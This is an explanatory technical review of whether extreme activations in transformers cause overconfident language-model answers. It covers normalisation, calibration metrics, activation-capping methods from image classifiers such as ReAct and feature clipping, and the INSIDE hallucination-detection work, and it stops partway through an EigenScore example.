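# Extreme activations in transformers and overconfident language model answers

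## Activations, confidence and three kinds of extreme value

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most current models use the transformer architecture, which turns each token into a long list of numbers, revises the list through a stack of layers, and then converts it into a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers computed inside the network are called activations. Most are small, but a few are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values of about 2,000 in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, while neighbouring activations had a median size of about 0.2.

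Language models also tend to be more confident in their answers than their accuracy justifies. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly answered a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when asked, replied that it was "100% confident" in its answer.

Several groups of researchers have proposed that very large activations raise the probability of a wrong answer, and that capping or removing them would make the model less sure of it. The idea is plausible because every probability a model produces depends on its activations. But this also means that almost any change inside the network will change confidence somewhere, so it is easy to read too much into the link. Its interpretation depends mostly on which activation, which token and which measure of confidence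 are involved.

### From hidden state to probability

Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with the word "Answer:" and the model has to supply a letter. The calculation that decides the letter takes place at that last token. At every layer the token carries a vector of several thousand numbers, its hidden state, and each position in the vector is a channel. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block). Neither replaces the hidden state. Each adds something to it, and Sun and colleagues write the rule as

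$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ stands for whatever the blocks of that layer compute. One consequence is that a large value written into a channel early on stays there until some later block adds a value of the opposite sign.

The attention block comes first. It normalises a copy of each token's hidden state and multiplies the result by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. It then compares the last token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to produce weights that sum to one. The attention output is essentially the weighted sum of the value vectors, and the block adds it to the last token's hidden state. Information passes between tokens only in attention blocks, so a huge number at the first token of the prompt can affect the answer only through them.

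The MLP block normalises the updated hidden state, expands it to a wider vector with another learned matrix and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry. In the gated version used in Llama and Qwen models, the block computes two wide vectors and multiplies them entry by entry. The resulting entries are the MLP activations, one per neuron. An output matrix then projects the vector back to the hidden state's width, and the block adds the result to the hidden state.

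It matters which of these places a researcher means by "a large activation". Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, traced one case through the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B. One MLP activation was −499, and the next largest was −37. After the output matrix projected the activations to the hidden state's width, the largest values were 328 and −303. When the researchers suppressed the neuron with the −499 activation, the largest outputs dropped to about 24, so the extreme MLP activation had produced the extreme hidden-state values.

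Normalisation comes in two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector from every channel, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and a learned shift. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and kept the division. Their RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, is

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2},$$

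with $g_i$ the learned scale of channel $i$. Multiply the whole vector by ten and the output stays the same, so only the proportions among the channels survive. Nor can the output grow without limit: *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, to give *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) its due, contains a proof that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the learned scale alone.

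After the last layer the hidden state of the last token passes through one more such step, the final normalisation. A last matrix then computes one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, as a weighted sum of the normalised channels. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two candidate tokens, A and B, the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-(z_A - z_B)})$, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.73 when A's score is higher by one.

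### A spike in a four-channel model

Suppose a toy model has four channels and two tokens, A and B. A's score is the normalised value of channel 1, and B's is that of channel 2. Channels 3 and 4 affect the scores only through the final normalisation, which is RMSNorm without a learned scale. For the hidden state (2, 1, 1, 1), the root mean square is $\sqrt{7/4}$, or 1.32, so the score difference is (2 − 1)/1.32 = 0.76 and A gets a probability of 0.68. Other hidden states give the following.

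| Hidden state | RMS | Score of A minus score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1, 1) | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| (2, 1, 1, 10) | 5.15 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| (2, 1, 1, 4), the 10 capped at 4 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | 5.07 | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| (4, 1, 1, 1), the 10 capped at 4 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| (2, 10, 1, 1) | 5.15 | −1.55 | 0.17 |

A spike of 10 in channel 1 makes the model more confident in A. The same spike in channel 4 makes it less confident. Channel 4 does not contribute directly to either score, but the spike increases the divisor, which shrinks the difference between the other channels. In channel 2, the spike changes the answer to B, with a probability of 0.83. Capping at 4 lowers confidence in one case and raises it in another. Whether an extreme activation raises or lowers confidence therefore depends on its channel and the weights that connect that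 channel to the tokens, and cannot be predicted from its size alone.

Without normalisation, channel 4 would have no effect, and the spike in channel 1 would raise A's probability to 0.9999. With RMSNorm, A's probability can never exceed 0.88 in this model, however large channel 1 becomes. Under LayerNorm, the states (2, 1, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1, 1) and (10, 1, 1, 1) all give A a probability of 0.91, because subtracting the mean leaves the same proportions in each. This happens only because three of the channels are equal. The spike in channel 4 still lowers A's probability to 0.57 under LayerNorm.

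Real models have thousands of channels and a learned scale, which they apply after the division. A channel with a scale near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the scores directly but still enlarges the divisor, as channel 4 does above. Researchers have found neurons in the last layers, known as entropy neurons, that work largely in this way. The final normalisation also treats each token separately, so the divisor for the answer's token includes a spike at that token but not one at the start of the prompt.

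### Confidence and how to measure it

The right-hand column shows token confidence, the probability that the model gives to its chosen token or answer option. For an answer of several tokens, one multiplies the probabilities, so four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66. This tends to give longer answers lower confidence, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 in this example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that even in multiple-choice tests, measured confidence depends on how it is calculated, including which tokens count as the answer.

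Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports, in words or as a number, when asked. The model generates this report as tokens too, so the "90" in "I am 90% sure" has its own token probability. Stated confidence can differ from the token probabilities of the answer, and changing an activation may affect one but not the other. Shorinwa and colleagues note that stated values lie mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. They also report conflicting evidence on calibration: some studies find that stated confidence is better calibrated than raw token probabilities, while others find that the reverse is generally true.

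*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as calibrated if, out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. If fewer are correct, the model is overconfident. Overconfidence is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9 is little evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model gets one in ten of those wrong.

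The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented set of 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
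|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one, and a claim about overconfidence also needs the direction of the gaps. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also caution that ECE depends on the choice of bins, and that a model can reach an ECE near zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Here that would mean a confidence of 0.63 for all 100 answers, which would be calibrated but wouldn't help find the errors.

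AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score finds errors. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, so 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip. A detector of wrong answers should give them higher scores, so the bet is instead that the wrong answer scores higher, and the scale is the same.

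In the example above, AUROC is 0.59, counting ties as half a win. Replacing the three confidence levels with 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 gives an ECE of zero, and replacing them with 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 gives an ECE of 0.33. AUROC stays at 0.59 in both cases because the order of the answers doesn't change. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the general result that no order-preserving transformation of the confidence scores can alter AUROC. A model can therefore have a perfect AUROC of 1.0 and still be grossly overconfident about its errors, for example if it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98.

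A detector that reads activations is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from activations whether an answer is correct. Its output is not the model's confidence. A high AUROC means that the activations contain information about which answers are wrong, but the model may still assign 0.95 confidence to all of those answers, or it may already be well calibrated. A high AUROC also does not show that these activations produced the model's confidence.

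In practice, the two properties are only weakly correlated for many confidence scores, according to work cited in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). The paper also cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 pairings of model and task. Semantic entropy is a score that rises as repeated answers to a question diverge in meaning. The paper estimates that filtering out errors without losing much usefulness requires an AUROC of about 0.95.

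Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration, though they call their review illustrative and may have missed cases. Outsiders also cannot read the activations of closed models. Work on the link between activations and confidence therefore relies on open models.

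### Massive activations, outlier channels and input-dependent extremes

"Spike", "outlier" and "extreme activation" cover at least three different things in this literature, and they have different prospects as causes of overconfidence.

A massive activation is a single huge number in a fixed channel at one of a few tokens, typically the first token of the prompt or a delimiter such as a full stop. Sun and colleagues offer a loose definition that requires a magnitude above 100 and at least or around 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. Massive activations also vary much less, relative to their mean, than ordinary activations do. Over 100 text sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in LLaMA2-13B the variation was about 1% of the mean. The activation at the median position of the 7B model averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of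 0.3.

An outlier channel, by contrast, is large at many or most tokens. The standard rule comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to compress models to 8-bit arithmetic and found that a few channels reduced the precision of everything else. They counted a channel as an outlier if its magnitude was at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose these cut-offs for practical reasons. The loss from compression disappeared with the threshold at 6.0, and the two percentages were strict enough to leave exactly one outlier in their smallest model, which had 125 million parameters. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlying values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels.

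Sun and colleagues applied nearly the same rule, magnitude above 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, but also required a channel to pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were channels with massive activations. Raman and colleagues instead require the channel's mean to exceed the mean of the whole activation matrix by more than four standard deviations, and the spread within the channel to stay below one third. A channel can pass one test and fail the other, so counts from different papers are not directly comparable. Magnitudes of 6 and 100 are not on a common scale either, because Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention and MLP matrices, which in most current models come after a normalisation step, while Sun and colleagues measured the raw hidden state.

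An input-dependent extreme is a large value at the answer's tokens that changes with the question and may be absent for some. There appears to be no agreed threshold for it, so experimenters choose their own cut-offs, which gives them some freedom to pick one that shows an effect.

The three kinds of extreme value differ in how well they could explain overconfidence. A massive activation is almost the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and it usually sits at a token far from the answer, so it is unlikely to explain why one particular answer is too confident. It could still shift the confidence of all answers together through attention. Outlier channels reach the answer's token and enter the final normalisation, but a channel that is equally large for every question mostly rescales all score differences alike. Engineers do the same deliberately when they divide a model's scores by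 a fixed "temperature", which Guo and colleagues found works surprisingly well for correcting miscalibrated classifiers. An input-dependent extreme could affect the confidence of particular answers. The last two kinds can overlap, since an outlier channel can be large everywhere and still vary with the question, in which case the varying part is the one to examine.

### Evidence for a causal claim

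To show that an extreme activation causes overconfidence, an experimenter first needs to find that it differs between wrong and right answers given with the same high confidence, say 0.9. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so without this matching, an activation that merely accompanies confidence would also differ between the two groups.

Such a difference is still a correlation. The next step is to change the activation while the model runs, leave everything else at that point in the computation unchanged, and see whether confidence changes, especially on wrong answers. Accuracy should be reported alongside confidence, since the intervention can also change the answers. A lower ECE is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a model is overconfident overall, anything that flattens its probabilities, including damage to the model, will usually lower ECE at first.

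The meaning of these results depends on how the activation was changed. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the activations to their own averages over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. This suggests that the model needs these values, but that their small variation has no visible effect on accuracy. Raman and colleagues also replaced massive activations with a mean, but they used the mean of the surrounding tensor, which is close to deleting the value. When they did this at the output of the MLP block in LLaMA2-13B, the model collapsed. Neither experiment measured calibration.

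Dettmers and colleagues report that zeroing at most seven outlier channels cut the average "top-1 softmax probability" from about 40% to about 20%. This figure is the largest attention weight inside the attention blocks, not the model's confidence in a token. They measured the effect on the model's predictions separately, using perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the tokens that actually occur in a text. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%.

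Last, the experiment needs a control that changes other activations equally. When Dettmers and colleagues zeroed seven random channels, perplexity rose by only 0.1%, which rules out the objection that removing any seven channels would have done as much harm. Controls sometimes overturn the expected result. Raman and colleagues replaced outlying channels in the query, key and value weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B with averages. At their loosest threshold, this raised perplexity from 7.83 to 10.97, but replacing the same number of random channels raised it to 14.04.

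The controls above match the number of channels or activations changed, but not the size of the change. Sun and colleagues compared zeroing massive activations with zeroing the same number of median-sized ones, and saw no loss from zeroing the median-sized ones. But setting an activation of 2,500 to zero moves the hidden state some ten thousand times further than setting one of 0.2 to zero. A stricter control would move the hidden state the same distance in other directions, at the same layer and token, and compare the effect on confidence in right and wrong answers.

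## Image classifiers that become less overconfident when large activations are capped

The idea of capping large activations to reduce overconfidence comes from work on out-of-distribution detection in image classification. This is the task of noticing inputs that fit none of the categories a classifier has learned. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so a network that has only learned to tell cats from dogs will still label a photograph of a cactus as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. That confidence is misplaced because neither label is right.

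### ReAct

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) studied ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They examined the activations of the penultimate layer (usually called features), which are multiplied by a matrix to compute the logits. On images from these categories, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit. On photographs of plants outside these categories, the averages varied widely between units, and some were sharply positive.

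Their method replaces every feature above a constant $c$ with $c$ and computes the logits from the result:

$$\bar z_i = \min(z_i, c), \qquad f(x) = W^\top \bar z + b.$$

The network needs no retraining. The researchers set the cap $c$ at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, which leaves 90% of those activations unchanged. In ResNet-50 this gave $c = 1.00$. They chose the percentile from seven candidates by testing each on images of random noise, rather than on the unfamiliar photographs used in the final test.

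The main metric is the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). Each image gets a score that should be higher for familiar images. The threshold is the score that 95% of familiar images exceed, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that also exceed it. Like AUROC, FPR95 depends only on the order of the scores and does not measure calibration. These are the ImageNet results, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images.

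| Score | FPR95 without cap | FPR95 with cap |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 66.95% | 58.28% |
| ODIN | 56.48% | 44.10% |
| Energy | 58.41% | 31.43% |

ODIN computes softmax confidence after slightly changing the input and dividing the logits by a temperature. The energy score is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ are the logits. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 25.05 percentage points against the previous best method, compares capped energy with uncapped ODIN. For softmax confidence, the closest equivalent of a language model's token confidence, the gain from capping was 8.67 points.

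The theoretical argument helps to explain this difference. Sun, Guo and Li model a feature on familiar images as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values set to zero. For unfamiliar images they use a skewed version of the same distribution, in which a more negative parameter $\epsilon$ means a longer right tail. The average amount that the cap removes is

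$$\mathbb{E}[z-\bar z] = (1-\epsilon)^2\,\sigma\,\phi(a) - (1-\epsilon)(c-\mu)\,[1-\Phi(a)], \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{(1-\epsilon)\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With $\mu = 0.5$, $c = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.042 for a symmetric distribution and 0.137 for $\epsilon = -0.4$. A larger $\sigma$ also increases it. The cap therefore removes more from unfamiliar images, whose features are both more variable and more skewed.

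To extend this to the logits, the proof assumes that the weights leading to each category have a positive sum. Adding a large enough positive constant to every weight guarantees this without changing the probabilities, because it raises all logits equally. The proof therefore covers only the overall level of the logits, which affects energy. It does not establish that the differences between logits shrink, and softmax confidence depends on those differences.

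The cap worked only at some thresholds and at one depth. At the 99th percentile, FPR95 for the energy score was 44.57%, and accuracy on familiar images was 75.12%, about the same as without a cap. At the 90th percentile, accuracy fell to 73.75%, and at the 65th percentile, FPR95 rose to 74.62%, worse than without a cap. Capping the output of earlier stages of the network also hurt detection, with an FPR95 of 63.87% at the third of four stages and 84.83% at the first. These results support capping the last features. However, Sun, Guo and Li did not compare the cap with an equally large change to ordinary features in the same layer.

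They also found a likely origin of the large features in batch normalisation, which rescales each activation with a mean and variance stored during training. The stored values may not suit unfamiliar images. When the researchers recomputed them from a batch of unfamiliar images, the uneven pattern disappeared, and AUROC on the plant photographs was 0.996, compared with 0.900 for the original network and 0.962 with the cap. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because capping also helped in a network with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from the current image. In that network, capping reduced FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58%.

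### Extreme activations as a warning sign

A cap discards whatever information the extreme values contain. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, kept the values and used their size to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{CEA}(x) = \bigl\lVert \max(k(x)-\tau,\,0)\bigr\rVert_2,$$

where $k(x)$ is the vector of penultimate features and $\tau$ is a threshold. CEA is zero when no feature exceeds $\tau$ and grows with the size of the excess. To set $\tau$, they took the 99.9th percentile of features on familiar tabular data, or the 99.999th for images, and multiplied it by 1.1. They then added CEA, with a weight, to an existing score for unfamiliarity. The classifier's own prediction and confidence stay as they were, so the method tests whether extreme activations accompany overconfidence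 and not whether they cause it.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean confidence that increases as inputs move away from the training data, not a gap between confidence and accuracy. They build on earlier proofs that in networks made of fully connected layers and ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, multiplying one input variable by an ever larger factor can drive the probability of one class towards 1. They also prove that in any network with a linear last layer, if the probability tends to 1 in this way, at least one penultimate feature must grow without limit. This is because a softmax probability tends to 1 only if a difference between logits grows without limit, and finite weights cannot produce that from bounded features. The converse does not follow, because a large feature can raise several logits equally or favour a different class.

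The researchers tested five tabular datasets. For most of them, they created unfamiliar records by multiplying one variable by a large factor. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing these from real records, first with softmax confidence alone and then with CEA added. The eICU data come from patients in American intensive care units, and the retinopathy data describe features of eye images.

| Data and model | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
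|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, ResNet | 0.479 → 0.695 | 0.306 → 0.873 | 0.132 → 0.936 |
| eICU, Transformer | 0.517 → 0.525 | 0.561 → 0.583 | 0.717 → 0.735 |
| Retinopathy, ResNet | 0.256 → 0.674 | 0.155 → 0.863 | 0.105 → 0.903 |
| Retinopathy, Transformer | 0.384 → 0.399 | 0.473 → 0.482 | 0.618 → 0.627 |

The ResNet became more confident as the records became more distorted. At a factor of 1,000, it was more confident on a real eICU record than on a distorted one only 13% of the time. Extreme activations revealed nearly all of this overconfidence. The transformers did not show the same pattern, and CEA barely helped them. Yet at a factor of 10, the eICU transformer's confidence was hardly better than chance at separating real records from distorted ones, even without the outsized features that CEA looks for. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers avoid the ResNet's growing confidence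 because attention is non-linear, whereas the earlier proofs apply to piecewise linear networks.

On images, the benefit depended on how artificial the unfamiliar input was. For a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, adding CEA to softmax confidence raised AUROC from 0.880 to 0.993 on scaled images and from 0.002 to 0.744 on images altered to maximise the model's error. On real images from other datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.884 to 0.887. A simple fully connected network trained on handwritten digits gained more than the ResNet-32 on real unfamiliar images, rising from 0.775 to 0.899.

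The researchers also summed the measure over all layers, dividing each layer's contribution by its number of units. At a factor of 1,000, every detection method did better on eICU with the penultimate layer alone, while many did better on the retinopathy data with all layers. The penultimate layer alone was better on average across the two datasets. Extreme values in other layers therefore carried some information, but including them did not reliably improve detection.

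### Clipping features to improve calibration

In *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, Tao, Dong and Xu (2024) compared wrong and correct predictions made with confidence above 0.95 by a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using ordinary test images. Some features were much larger on average and had a thicker-tailed distribution when the prediction was wrong.

This is close to the matched comparison that a causal claim needs, but the wrong and correct predictions are only loosely matched. Both had confidence above 0.95, but the wrong ones were already less certain before any clipping. The entropy of their output probabilities (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) was 0.082, compared with 0.003 for the correct ones.

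The method caps activations as ReAct does but chooses the cap differently. Tao and colleagues selected the threshold $c$ that maximized the likelihood of the correct labels in a validation set. Clipping made the model less sure of its confident predictions, raising entropy to 0.572 for the wrong ones and 0.153 for the correct ones. The increase was about three times as large for the wrong predictions.

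The paper's theoretical explanation treats a feature before ReLU as a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. ReLU sets half of its values to zero, and clipping sets every value above $c$ to $c$. The paper argues that features with a larger $\sigma$ lose more information, which makes the prediction less certain. Wrong predictions have the larger $\sigma$, so clipping should affect them more. The paper writes the difference in feature entropy before and after clipping as a function of $c$ and $\sigma$, and plots the function's derivative to check that the difference increases with $\sigma$.

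That derivation contains a sign error. If $H_c$ is the entropy of the positive half of the distribution, the entropy before clipping should be $\log 2 + \tfrac12 H_c$, but the paper subtracts the second term. With the correct sign, the difference in entropy eventually falls as $\sigma$ grows, so the theorem does not hold in general. The entropy of a model's answer also depends on the output weights, not just on the entropy of the features. The measured change in output entropy is better evidence than the proof.

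Capping large activations lowered expected calibration error (ECE, given here in per cent) in all the convolutional networks tested without other calibration methods. Temperature scaling is a useful comparison because it divides every logit by the same number, whatever the size of individual features.

| Data and model | Original | Clipped | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
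| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 3.98 | 5.72 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.69 | 1.74 | 2.08 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 6.66 | 3.08 | 1.65 |

Clipping hardly changed the accuracy of the ResNet-50 models, which went from 95.05% to 94.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.70% to 76.74% on CIFAR-100. But in the three ResNet-50 rows, temperature scaling alone achieved 83% to 91% of clipping's reduction in ECE, and in DenseNet-121 it reduced ECE more than clipping did. Rescaling the logits, without regard to which features are extreme, therefore gives most of the improvement. Clipping the logits also worked nearly as well as clipping the features, with an ECE of 1.21 on CIFAR-10. Clipping one layer before the penultimate left ECE at 4.42, and clipping one layer earlier still left it at 14.42 and reduced accuracy to 78.12%.

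Calibration depended heavily on the threshold. The CIFAR-10 model had an ECE of 1.10 at $c = 0.23$. At $c = 0.15$ its accuracy was similar but its ECE exceeded 25, which Tao and colleagues attribute to underconfidence. A cap lowers confidence by an amount that has to be tuned on labelled data, and doesn't correct each prediction towards its true chance of being right.

### Transformer classifiers

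On ViT-L-16, a vision transformer, clipping reduced ECE on ImageNet only from 5.24 to 5.04. Tao and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the model making few overconfident predictions. Their counts suggest that it was even underconfident at confidences between 0.90 and 0.95, where it was right on 3,385 of 3,477 images, or 97.4%. ResNet-50 was right on 86.3% of the images in the same range. At confidences above 0.8, the transformer's errors still had larger features than its correct predictions. A difference in activations therefore does not by itself imply that a model is overconfident, or that a cap will help.

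Capping had already performed poorly on transformers in tests of out-of-distribution detection. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that capping improved its detection method on convolutional networks but made it worse on transformers. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider family of methods that alter features before computing a score. Some methods that led established benchmarks did no better than random guessing on transformer-based models.

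Zhao and colleagues also examined why capping works where it does. They divided the range of feature values into 100 intervals and calculated how much each contributes to the largest logit. They then looked for the set of multipliers, one per interval, that best separates familiar from unfamiliar images, while limiting the multipliers' overall size. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the plant photographs, the resulting multipliers acted much like ReAct's cap on large features. They also reversed the sign of small features, so even in this network, changing more than the extreme values was useful.

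*CORE* (2026) attributes one such failure to normalisation. ASH, a method that sets features below a percentile to zero, fell to near-chance AUROC on a vision transformer with ImageNet. ASH relies on the sparse features that ReLU produces, with many values at or near zero, while LayerNorm spreads a transformer's features more evenly. This is only indirect evidence about capping, since ASH removes small values and ReAct limits large ones, but both methods depend on the shape of the feature distribution.

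### From unfamiliar images to wrong answers

Most of this evidence concerns inputs for which the classifier has no right answer. A language model that misremembers the year of a well-known battle has been asked an ordinary question that does have one. Results for one kind of input need not hold for the other. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE on familiar images from 13.33% to 4.39%, but raised AUROC for detecting real unfamiliar images only from 0.750 to 0.755. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores for detecting misclassified familiar images and unfamiliar images. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding the misclassified images, in both convolutional networks and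 transformers. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the architecture and on how far the images were from the training data. The experiment by Tao and colleagues is the closest to the language-model case, since it compares errors with correct answers on ordinary inputs.

In ResNet-50, the output matrix multiplies the penultimate features directly, so doubling a feature doubles its contribution to each logit. A language model applies a final normalisation before the output matrix, so capping activations before that normalisation can raise confidence as well as lower it, as in the four-channel example. The theorem about features growing without limit also does not apply to the normalised features, because RMSNorm's bounded output keeps every probability below 1, though sometimes only slightly.

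The batch-normalisation explanation also doesn't transfer to language models, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm calculate their statistics from the current token and store none from training. ResNet-50 has one vector of non-negative features per image, whereas a language model produces a hidden state at every layer for every token, with large values of both signs. A method that applies the cap to a language model, as INSIDE later did, must therefore specify where to apply it and whether to limit both tails.

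## Clipping hidden states in language models: the INSIDE experiments

In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the cap from image classifiers to language models. They plotted activations from the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and found many extreme values. They proposed that these values make the model more likely to give a wrong answer confidently and to repeat it every time. To counter this, they limited the extreme values while the model generated its answers, which they call test-time feature clipping.

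The paper is mainly about detecting hallucinations, which here means plausible but false answers. So its experiments measure how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. The claim about extreme values motivates one step of the method.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so its answer to a question can vary from one run to the next. Many detection methods sample several answers and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the answers are unreliable.

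Comparing a model's repeated answers fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B ten times which team had won the most Stanley Cups in ice hockey, and each time it named the Detroit Red Wings instead of the Montreal Canadiens. The model was equally consistent when it correctly answered that the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called "electors". The average negative log probability of the tokens was also nearly the same, at 0.366 for the wrong answer and 0.361 for the right one.

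Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher.

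Tan and colleagues also tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can fall below 0.5 because the selected errors hardly vary, while some right answers do. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on the self-consistent errors. Probes trained on hidden states reached 0.75 to 0.86, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors, but Tan and colleagues did not examine whether extreme values carry it. They suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training as possible causes of the errors, but leave the question open.

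How often answers agree also depends on the sampling settings. Both groups used a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every difference between token scores. If a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the first answer's probability rises to 0.84 at this temperature, and all ten samples match it 19% of the time, instead of 3% at a temperature of 1. Chen and colleagues use "self-consistent" and "overconfident" almost interchangeably, but ten identical answers don't imply a token probability close to 1.

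### EigenScore

Sampled answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. Asked from whom the United States won its independence, LLaMA-7B answered "britain", "england" and "great britain" in different samples, and a word-overlap score wrongly flagged the answer because the wording differed. Chen and colleagues instead compare hidden states, which should be similar for answers with similar meanings.

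For each of $K$ sampled answers, they take the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. These vectors, each with $d$ channels, form the columns of a matrix $Z$. The next step is to compute

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z, \qquad J_d = I_d - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $J_d$ subtracts from each vector its own average over channels. The result has one row and one column per answer, and an entry is large when the two answers have similar vectors. EigenScore is

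$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. Each eigenvalue measures how far the answers extend in one of $K$ independent directions. The constant $\alpha = 0.001$ prevents the logarithm of zero.

Suppose three sampled answers have vectors of length 1 after centring, and vectors for different answers are at right angles. Then $\Sigma$ has a 1 wherever two answers agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The scores below use base-10 logarithms.

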